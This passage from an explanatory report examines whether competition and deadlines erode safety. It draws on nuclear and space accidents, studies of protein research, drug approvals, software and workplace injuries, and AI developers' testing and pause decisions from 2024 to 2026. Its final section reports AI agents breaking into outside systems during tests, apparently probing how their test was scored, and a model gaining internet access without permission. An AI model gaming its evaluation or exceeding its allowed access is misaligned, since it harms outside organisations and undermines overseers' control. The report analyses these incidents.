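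Accidents helped drive these changes. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps needed to explode, and a single switch kept it from exploding. Officers sometimes resisted safety devices that might stop a weapon from working when they needed it. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, claimed that the Air Force kept the launch code on its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros for years. The Air Force has denied this.

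A state has its own reasons to prevent accidents with its weapons, since its own people are usually nearby. Fitting bombs with locks also does little to slow their production. In the terms of the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, these precautions sacrifice little speed, so even fierce competitors could take them. Competitors are more likely to skip precautions that take months, such as another test flight.

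The space shuttle *Challenger* disaster shows that schedule pressure can arise without a close rival. On the evening before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that cold weather could stop the rockets' rubber seals from working. NASA managers challenged the warning, and the company's managers withdrew it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven people on board.

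The Soviet Union had no shuttle in service at the time. NASA was short of money and had promised its customers and Congress far more flights than it could manage, with a target of 24 a year by 1990. Europe's Ariane rocket competed for commercial satellites, but this was nothing like the race to the Moon. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), puts less weight on pressure that night than on years of growing used to damaged seals. Familiarity may also have made pure oxygen seem safe in 1967. An accident during a race can therefore have causes that would have existed without the race.

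### Races against an opponent who was not racing as feared

The American bomb project began because scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. But in the summer of 1942, as the US Army was taking charge of the American project, German officials decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to be used in the war and kept their research small.

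A weapons project that has gathered staff, money and factories can outlast the threat that started it. In November 1944, an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, but almost everyone else stayed, and by then the war with Japan was a reason to continue. The project's plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, had only just started to separate plutonium. Between then and 1947, Hanford released about 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, mostly in 1945, partly because operators processed the fuel after only a short cooling period.

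The haste continued even after the fighting ended. Two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died after separate accidents while handling the same plutonium core. Daghlian's accident happened six days after Japan announced its surrender, and Slotin's nine months later.

The "missile gap" was a mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence predicted that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 election. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, American analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four, and the United States had more. Kennedy's administration still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

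Khrushchev had encouraged the error. Shortly before the R-16 exploded, he boasted at the United Nations that his factories were turning out rockets "like sausages". The R-16 was supposed to make the boast true. His bluff frightened the Americans into building more missiles, and their lead then gave his own engineers more reason to hurry. In Fearon's theory of war, this kind of incentive to exaggerate can cause bargaining to fail, but here the exaggeration sped up the race.

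### How secrecy kept the haste going

The Soviet press reported that Nedelin had died in an air crash, and the government told the families of other victims to say the same. It did not admit the truth until 1989, so the public could not demand an explanation and engineers elsewhere could not learn from the accident.

Secrecy also caused harm on the day of the accident. RussianSpaceWeb reports that guards would not let the engineer carrying the missile's electrical diagram onto the pad, so the diagram was unavailable. Officials at first refused to tell the hospital which chemical had poisoned the survivors.

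Soviet secrecy may also have contributed to deaths abroad. In March 1961, a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died in a fire in a test chamber filled with oxygen-rich air. The Soviet Union concealed the accident for 25 years. Some writers have wondered whether knowing about it would have made NASA more careful with Apollo, though American researchers had already had oxygen fires.

A state that hides its failures also looks stronger to its rivals. American intelligence had evidence of a failed launch in October 1960 and saw that the Soviet Union did not try to launch another intercontinental missile for 12 weeks. But The Space Review shows that five years later the CIA still had to infer which missile had exploded. If Washington had known at once that the newest Soviet missile had destroyed itself and killed the head of the missile forces, the missile gap would have been harder to believe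 in. The Soviet government did not want to reveal this because doing so would have exposed its weakness.

### Whether arms races lead to war

Arms races could be dangerous even when nobody neglects safety, if they make war more likely. Political scientists have tested whether they do by counting disputes between states and checking which disputes followed a rapid arms build-up on both sides.

In 1979 Michael Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes involving major powers between 1816 and 1965. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes with an arms race (82%), but in only 3 of the 71 without one (4%). Critics objected that he had counted each pair of opponents in the two world wars as a separate case, which meant that a few large wars supplied most of his evidence.

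Paul Diehl corrected for this in 1983 and used a different measure of military build-ups. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and that 10 of the 13 wars he studied had no such build-up beforehand. Susan Sample re-examined the disagreement in 1997 and concluded that build-ups do make disputes more likely to escalate. In later work she found this pattern mainly before 1945, and nuclear weapons may have changed it.

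These studies begin with disputes, so they leave out arms races that passed without a dispute. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison avoided this problem in 2005 by first identifying arms races between established rivals and then looking at what followed. They found that disputes and wars were more common during the races. Rider, Diehl and Michael Findley argued in 2011 that this connection depends heavily on the history of the rivalry.

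Cause and effect are hard to separate in this history. States that expect to fight buy weapons, so hostility could produce both the arms race and the war. Researchers can control for past disputes and the balance of power, but not for everything each government feared. The safest conclusion is that an arms race is a warning sign and probably adds some danger of its own. The statistics cover wars, so they don't show how often racing states have accidents.

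### Accidents leave better records than safe haste

Investigators open an inquiry when people die, but rarely when a rushed project succeeds. Apollo 8, in December 1968, was only the second crewed flight of an Apollo spacecraft and the first on a Saturn V, which had lost two engines on its previous test. NASA sent it around the Moon partly because it feared the Soviet Union would get there first. The crew came home safely, and people remember the decision as bold. The Soviet Voskhod 2 flight of 1965, which included the first spacewalk, also went ahead without a fully successful test. Komarov's troubled flight might also be remembered as bold if his parachute had opened.

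Accident reports alone cannot show how dangerous haste is, because they leave out the hurried projects that went well. If 90 of every 100 projects in a race were hurried, and haste made no difference to safety, about nine accidents in ten would still follow haste. Hidden accidents can have the opposite effect and make haste look safer than it was. The Soviet government kept the R-16 explosion out of the public record for almost three decades. To work out how much danger haste added, historians would need a list of rushed projects that went well and of similar projects that nobody rushed.

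## Measured effects of competition and deadlines on quality and safety

Other fields do have such lists, and researchers have used them to compare hurried with unhurried work across thousands of protein structures, hundreds of medicines and many software projects. Unlike the paid races, these comparisons mostly involve people doing their real jobs.

People may hurry because a rival could finish first or because they have a deadline, with or without a rival. According to the race argument, having a rival leaves a state with less time, and having less time reduces safety. Studies of deadlines can test only the second claim.

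### Racing to publish a protein's structure

The best field evidence on rivalry comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first laboratory to publish a shape gets most of the credit. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies this competition using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with scores for how well each structure fits the experimental data. The scores measure how carefully a laboratory did the work, regardless of how interesting the protein is.

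Hill and Stein's main sample contains 20,434 proteins, each solved for the first time. They estimated each protein's promise by predicting how often other scientists would cite the result, based on facts that researchers could have known beforehand, such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

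Among structures from universities and companies, laboratories raced each other on about 6% of the less promising proteins, and the rate was about four percentage points higher for the promising ones. Laboratories finished the promising proteins two and a half months sooner, on work that typically took 1.8 years, but the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, this is a drop from the 50th percentile to the 24th.

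Promising proteins may be harder to solve, but this seems to explain little of the gap in quality, which shrinks by only about 10% after adjusting for protein size, a strong predictor of difficulty. The gap also remains when Hill and Stein compare projects led by the same scientist, so careless scientists choosing popular proteins can't fully explain it.

The main response to the objection that promising proteins may be harder to solve uses structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams tasked with solving a wide variety of proteins. Any extra difficulty should affect these groups too, but they had less to lose by coming second because they published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories.

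The structural-genomics groups also did worse work on promising proteins, by about 0.26 standard deviations, but they spent longer on them. Hill and Stein subtract these differences from those at other laboratories and attribute the remainder to competition. By this estimate, competition made laboratories finish promising proteins over four months sooner and lowered the quality of the work by 0.4 standard deviations, equivalent to a drop from the median to about the 34th percentile. They consider the estimate conservative because the structural-genomics groups may have competed a little too.

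The subtraction is valid only if hidden difficulty rises with promise equally for both kinds of laboratory. It may not, since the public groups worked on smaller and less studied proteins. They might also have dropped a promising protein that proved difficult, while a university laboratory kept going because it had more to gain. The archive's dates also leave out the time spent growing crystals, when a laboratory can cut corners, and include time spent writing the paper.

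A more direct comparison gives a weaker result. Laboratories that were actually in a race finished about five months sooner than others, but their work was of almost the same quality. Hill and Stein argue that this comparison understates the effect because a recorded race is a poor measure of how much competition researchers expected. They therefore use the fact that human proteins attract more competition because of their medical uses. This method suggests that raising the chance of a race by 3.3 percentage points shortens a project by about two months and lowers quality by 0.2 standard deviations.

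Poor measurement doesn't fully explain why the two results differ, because it should shrink the effects on time and quality by about the same factor. The direct comparison gives an effect on time about 12 times smaller than the other method, but an effect on quality nearly 400 times smaller. Some other factor must make the loss of quality look too small in the recorded races or too large among human proteins. For example, two teams may be more likely to finish at about the same time when a protein is easy to solve.

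### Asking scientists about an imaginary rival

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that varied only the threat from a rival. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told a randomly chosen group that the chance of another team working on something very similar was below 10%, and told the rest that it was above 90%.

Biologists who expected a rival planned to finish their work in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who expected none. They also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments, and scored 3.4% lower on an index of six precautions. In a larger survey of 8,237 scientists, the threat of a rival shortened the planned time in every field. It also lowered the quality index in 10 of 11 groups, and the drop was statistically significant in nine.

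This is good evidence that rivalry makes scientists plan to hurry, but fewer than one in ten of those contacted for the larger survey completed it. Respondents also reported only what they would do, and some may have been reluctant to admit they would skip checks. Taken at face value, their answers suggest that scientists can give up a third of their time and still keep most of their precautions.

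Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied what scientists lose when another team publishes first. A summary by iSchools, a consortium of university information schools, reports that the second team was nearly 20% less likely to publish in a top journal. However, the 877 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed substantially overestimated both how likely they were to be beaten and how much they would lose if they were. States that made the same mistake would hurry more than the real danger of losing justified, even if they did not disagree about values.

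### Medicines approved just before a deadline

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked to deadlines for deciding whether to approve new medicines, under agreements with the drug industry. It has no rival agency that might approve a medicine first, so these deadlines create time pressure without a race.

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared medicines the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times. Of the medicines approved just before a deadline, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black-box" warning, the FDA's strongest, compared with 3% of the others.

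The FDA disputed the data and the explanation. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* quotes Janet Woodcock, the agency's drug chief, as saying the FDA "won't approve a drug if we are not ready" and can always refuse approval.

Carpenter then corrected the data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, he admitted that his team had left out "four or five of the black box warnings", but said the FDA had missed many too. He released his raw data and a 151-page memo. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives the revised rates as 15% for the 88 medicines approved just before a deadline and 5% for the 226 others, all approved between 1993 and 2005. The revised rates also include more recent events.

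The correction reduced the ratio between the two groups' rates from nearly five to about three. It mattered because there were few cases. The revised percentages correspond to about 13 problem medicines in the first group and 11 in the second. Allowing for chance, the true ratio could plausibly be between about 1.4 and 6.5.

The more serious difficulty is that nobody assigned medicines to deadlines at random. Reviewers probably take longer over a medicine that raises safety questions, so it is more likely to be approved near the deadline. It would also be more likely to cause problems later, however much time the reviewers had. The threefold difference therefore does not isolate the effect of deadlines. Deadlines may still do harm, and records of the FDA's advisory committees suggest that they can interfere with discussion late in a review.

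### Software written in a hurry

Software development is closer to AI development, and researchers have often studied time pressure in it. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers and found that the pressure usually comes from underestimating how much work a project needs, so most of this research concerns deadlines rather than rivals.

Of the reviewed papers that tested the effects of pressure statistically, nine found that small or moderate pressure made development more efficient, and two found that it made development less efficient. In two of those nine, too much pressure reversed the benefit. For quality, nine papers found that pressure lowered it, and three found that pressure raised it or made no clear difference. These counts make the evidence look firmer than it is, because they treat weak and strong results alike. One of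 the papers counted as showing lower quality has a p-value of 0.4, meaning that chance alone would often produce a difference at least that large.

Moderate pressure can therefore raise productivity while harming quality, though some projects seem to escape the harm. Hale and colleagues found no significant increase in defects in projects with shortened schedules at a well-organised company. But Cataldo found that in projects spread over several sites, the expected number of defects was 47% higher at the highest level of time pressure than at the lowest. He measured pressure by how many tasks people were handling at once, and handling many tasks may cause errors even when no deadline is near.

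In an experiment by Mäntylä and Itkonen, hurried software testers missed more defects but found more per hour. By pooling the results of several hurried testers, a company could use 59% less effort to find about as many defects as unhurried testers would, or find 71% more with the same effort. A developer with little time before a release could therefore recover some of the lost safety by hiring more testers.

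Pressure and extra people can't speed up every task. In an experiment by Topi and colleagues, participants writing database queries worked no faster under pressure and got fewer of them right. The review also cites Frederick Brooks' rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Alignment research may have the same limit if each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

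Time pressure had some effects that could help safety. In one experiment, people under pressure were more willing to report bad news, and in another they were less likely to persist with a failing project. But outside the laboratory, people usually respond to time pressure by skipping checks. Verner and colleagues studied eight failed projects and found that in six of them, overambitious delivery dates had led developers to omit quality controls. Like the accident reports, their study covered only failures, so it offers no comparison with successful projects.

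### Workplace injuries and earnings forecasts

Financial targets can also put safety at risk. Investors often punish a company whose quarterly earnings fall even slightly below stock-market analysts' forecasts. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether managers who strain to meet these forecasts allow more workers to get hurt.

The researchers matched injury records from 2002 to 2011 with the finances of 868 American companies, leaving out banks and some regulated industries. The resulting data contained more than 35,000 yearly records of individual workplaces, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. The researchers assumed that companies that met their earnings forecast exactly, or beat it by no more than two cents, were under the most pressure.

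In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Caskey and Ozel report that companies that met or narrowly beat earnings forecasts had about 12% more injuries than those that missed them or beat them comfortably. Injuries rose with output per worker, which suggests that people worked faster or longer. They also rose with cuts to a broad category of spending that includes safety training and supervision.

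Nobody observed the pressure directly, so companies were grouped by how their quarterly earnings compared with forecasts. A company that narrowly missed its forecast was therefore put in the comparison group, though it had probably strained just as hard. A busy quarter could also raise both earnings and injuries. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because companies that comfortably beat their forecasts were presumably busy too and had fewer injuries.

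Later studies found similar results. A 2023 study by Qian and colleagues, reported in UCLA Anderson Review, found injury rates 10% higher in companies targeted by short sellers, investors who profit if a share price falls. Thomas and colleagues found in 2022 that companies close to their earnings forecasts released 15% more toxic chemicals. Other research found that workplaces became safer in the two years after private-equity firms took a company off the stock market. New owners also change many other things, so this improvement may not have come from the loss of quarterly targets.

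The link between earnings pressure and injuries was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries cost employers more in insurance, and in companies that relied on government contracts. Caskey and Ozel think these conditions make it harder for managers to ignore the cost of injuries. If so, pressure harms safety most when the people who set the pace don't bear the cost of an accident.

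### Separating rivalry from lack of time

| Evidence | Does the threat from a rival vary? | Does the time limit vary? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein, protein archive | Yes, with the promise of the protein | No, researchers choose how long to take | Quality 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Hill and Stein, survey of structural biologists | Yes, at random | No, respondents choose how long to take | 34% less time, 3.4% lower quality index |
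| Carpenter and colleagues, medicines | No | Yes, some approvals come just before a deadline | Serious problems in 15% against 5% |
| Testing experiment in Kuutila and colleagues | No | Yes, set by the experimenters | Fewer defects found, but more per hour |
| Caskey and Ozel, injuries | No, the pressure comes from investors | Partly, since the quarter has a fixed end | About 12% more injuries |

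The survey experiment best isolates the effect of rivalry, and the software experiments best isolate the effect of too little time. The research on earnings isolates neither, because managers respond to a financial target as well as a date. None of these studies adds a rival while keeping the available time the same, so they can't show whether rivalry does harm in ways other than reducing that time, for example by making laboratories more secretive.

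If rivalry lowers safety only by reducing the time available, two states could recover most of that safety by agreeing to go more slowly, even if they kept separate systems. A shared project could still be rushed without a rival, because its governments might set an ambitious deadline for political reasons, as NASA did with its shuttle flights before the *Challenger* disaster.

### From common failures to rare ones

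These studies support the direction of the effect that Critch and Russell assume. People tend to finish sooner when they have a rival, and people with less time tend to produce worse work or take fewer precautions. The same could easily happen in AI development, where researchers also compete to be first and need time to test what they build.

The size of the effect is much harder to apply to AI, because all these studies count failures that happen often. Companies under earnings pressure typically reported about four injuries a year for every 100 workers, and at least one medicine in 20 had a serious safety problem. An AI catastrophe would be far rarer, and nobody has a comparable set of cases to count. If haste doubled the risk of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 projects to 2 in 1,000, a researcher would need records of about 23,500 hurried projects and as many unhurried ones to have an 80%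 chance of detecting the difference.

Common failures may also be a poor guide to rare ones. There is reason to expect haste to increase both, since a skipped check can lead to either. But developers might keep the precautions against catastrophe and cut those against minor faults. They could also do the reverse, because customers notice minor faults at once, while a safeguard against a rare disaster may seem useless for years.

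Mistakes in structural biology can also be corrected. Hill and Stein found that later work closed about 75% of the quality gap between the original structures and those they would have expected without competition. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and they estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. If two states' hurried system caused a catastrophe, they might not be able to repair the damage, however much they spent.

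The less racing raises the risk of disaster, the more easily a deal could fail. In the earlier lottery example, the risk was 5% for a shared project and 30% for a race, a sixfold increase, larger than any of the effects measured here. With the highest enmity on the scale, a deal was possible as long as neither state put its chance of winning the race above 68%. If racing only tripled the risk, as in the comparison of medicines, the limit would fall to about 56%. If racing raised the risk by 12%, as in the comparison of injuries, the limit would be just over 50%. Slight optimism on both sides would then prevent a deal, but the race would also add less than one percentage point to the risk of disaster.

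## How AI developers have treated safety under competition, 2024 to 2026

Companies are already racing each other to build the most capable AI systems. Their conduct is direct evidence of how a close rival affects AI safety work, which studies of proteins, medicines and software can only suggest. It also helps show whether a leader will give up some of its lead for safety, and whether rivals that all say they want to slow down can do so together.

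In other respects, companies' behavior is a poor guide to how states would behave. A company that loses the race may lose its customers or its independence, but it doesn't fear invasion, so it has less reason than a state to gamble. It also depends on customers and investors, who may press it to hurry even when no rival is close. The leading American companies are under one government that could impose the same rules on all of them, while two states have no authority above them. The companies' rivalry did not begin with a failed negotiation over what a jointly owned system should do, so it can't be used to test the first claim of the race argument.

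### Less time for testing

In May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. The release was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. According to a Washington Post story that the Sun Journal carried that July, testers squeezed the framework's evaluations into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the newspaper's three anonymous sources said. William Saunders, an engineer who had resigned that February, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet release dates.

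OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team said a week was enough but acknowledged the timing was tight. The team had rehearsed beforehand and lined up human evaluators in several cities. Company leaders had also agreed that if the results were alarming, they would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested.

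In addition to the framework's evaluations, more than 100 outside testers looked for dangerous behaviour between early March and late June, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*. Some of this testing therefore took place after the launch, although OpenAI held back some audio and video features in the meantime. OpenAI presented the model one day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that competition influenced the launch date, but it is unclear how much, since companies also set launch dates for other reasons.

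In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to evaluate its newer model o3, compared with six months for GPT-4 before its release in 2023, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) puts the number of sources at eight, some on OpenAI's staff and some outside testers. One tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

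The sources also complained about which tests OpenAI ran. To find out how dangerous a model could become if misused, testers can train it further on a subject such as biology and then test it again. OpenAI had promised such tests but had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models. It had also tested unfinished versions of models and then released later ones. OpenAI replied that the tested and released versions were nearly identical and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A spokesperson referred Obsolete, an AI industry newsletter that asked about the story, to the company's updated framework.

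Shortening testing from six months to one week is a cut of about 96%. The biologists in Hill and Stein's survey planned to give up only about a third of their time, so their small loss of quality is weak evidence about the effects of a cut this deep. Automation, like extra software testers, could make up for some of the lost time, but not for skipped tests. Neither news report measures how much extra risk resulted from the shorter tests, and a model that differs little from the previous one may need less testing.

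### Promises that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI updated its framework a few days after the Financial Times report. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism.

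The condition about overall risk relies on reasoning similar to that in Tan's model, where holding back achieves nothing because the rival deploys an equally dangerous system anyway. This reasoning is more plausible for some dangers than for others. A second system that gives out the same harmful instructions may add little risk, but one that could escape control adds a new way for things to go wrong.

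The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how far standards could fall. If two developers both kept this rule, neither could go below the other, so they could not push each other's standards down. Both could still lower their standards in response to a third developer that had no such rule. The clause permits OpenAI to lower its requirements but is not evidence that it has done so.

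Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded with an emphasis on safety, had made a stronger promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

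Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy lists the protections that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should adopt, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It acknowledges that the situation it warns about "has not yet arisen".

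Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors are containing the risk, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless rival. This fits the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can be careful without losing the race only when its lead is large. The promises were still in an appendix to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated July 2026.

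Besides competition, Anthropic's post explaining the change (2026) blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of telling when a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. More advanced models would also need some protections that no single company could provide. The post cites a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible". Anthropic would have had trouble meeting that standard even without a rival, although it could have waited until the standard was achievable. According to Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in comments to Business Insider.

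Version 3.0 also added some safeguards. Anthropic must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances. It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, though it describes the goals as "not hard commitments".

Competition can also spread good practice. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its original one. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then became more interested in the practice, but accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". His evidence is his own recollection.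 Recruits would also put little of this pressure on a secret national programme. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic also races to build more capable systems, which pushes its competitors to do the same.

### Pauses after agents reached outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had since paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training for several weeks.

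In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet without permission, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Late that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests.

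Published accounts do not establish whether haste caused the incidents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face break-in and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. This familiar kind of alignment failure could also happen in an unhurried project. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the September incident to a configuration error.

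OpenAI's later checks suggest that more testing would have helped. Before resuming training, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and in under two weeks they found flaws that nobody had known about. A similar exercise before July might have found some of them in time. But OpenAI may have skipped that exercise because it trusted its existing barriers, as NASA had trusted pure oxygen, rather than because it was short of time.

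The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in 2026, including one in its monitoring of agents. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The two organisations said in October that they had not verified the fixes.

These pauses show that a company can stop some of its work without waiting for its rivals to agree. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull that August to the yellow flag in a motor race, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He pointed out that the AI companies had no formal agreement of this kind, so each risked being overtaken. OpenAI's September pause was short, which limited that risk.

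### A delay without an incident

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

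The company was also moving people from making models more capable to working on safety and security. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved and that more than 100 other employees were following. Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. But smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the lost time.

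Outsiders cannot check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company decides for itself when its security is good enough. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides which research counts.

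The same blog post gives a reason to believe the delay was real. In October, before its shares went on sale, Anthropic had told investors in its prospectus that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there could have had legal consequences. The company also acknowledged in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

Delaying the release of a finished model loses sales and protects the public from misuse, but unlike a delay in training, it lets the company use the model to build the next one. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In a race between states, the capability of each side's best system would matter even if neither released it. Pauses in training are therefore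 more relevant to states than the delay of Mythos or the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

Critics doubt that a six-week delay is enough to matter. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. On that view, Anthropic's delay is evidence that a company will slow down somewhat for safety, but not that it will slow down as much as safety requires.

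### Comparing the episodes

| Episode | Change | Reason given | After a known incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Main risk tests squeezed into a week | Launch date, according to staff | No |
| o3, 2025 | Days of testing, compared with six months for GPT-4 | Competition, according to sources; automation, according to OpenAI | No |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Requirements may change if a rival is careless | A change in the overall danger | No |
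| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Pledge to pause dropped | Competitors, politics, unclear thresholds | No |
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September 2026 | Two weeks and 11 days | Agents' unauthorised activity | Yes |
| Anthropic's pause, August 2026 | Several weeks without higher-risk training | Security and alignment | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Public release shelved | Results of internal tests | Yes, though the tests came before any release |
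| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | At least six weeks before pretraining | Higher standards | No, according to Amodei |

Developers mostly became more cautious after something had gone wrong. A visible accident persuades managers to be careful and lets them justify it to investors, but waiting for one is worrying if the first serious accident could be the catastrophe itself. The main exception is Anthropic's November delay, though it came only months after that summer's incidents.

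The record covers two companies and a few decisions. The accounts of pauses come from the companies themselves, while those of rushed testing come mostly from anonymous insiders, who are more likely to talk to a journalist when they are unhappy. Companies that skipped tests without anyone complaining do not appear in the record.

There is also no comparison group. The closest is OpenAI's own history, since it had fewer strong competitors when it tested GPT-4 than when it tested o3. But its tools, business and release frequency also changed over that period, so the fall in testing time from months to days cannot all be due to competition. It is reasonable to infer that competition shortened the tests, because the people involved said it did, but how much time OpenAI would have allowed without competitors is unknown.

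### Rivals that agree and still race

In July 2026, employees of AI companies argued in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that competition limits how careful developers can be. On 12 September, Amodei proposed in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees and, among other measures, that industry and democratic governments together control the pace of development. He committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access whatever other companies did, but joint control of the pace needs other companies to take part.

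*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a single day. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) observes that any of them could in theory have slowed down at any time. Their proposals, however, depended on mutual cooperation and, to some extent, on regulation.

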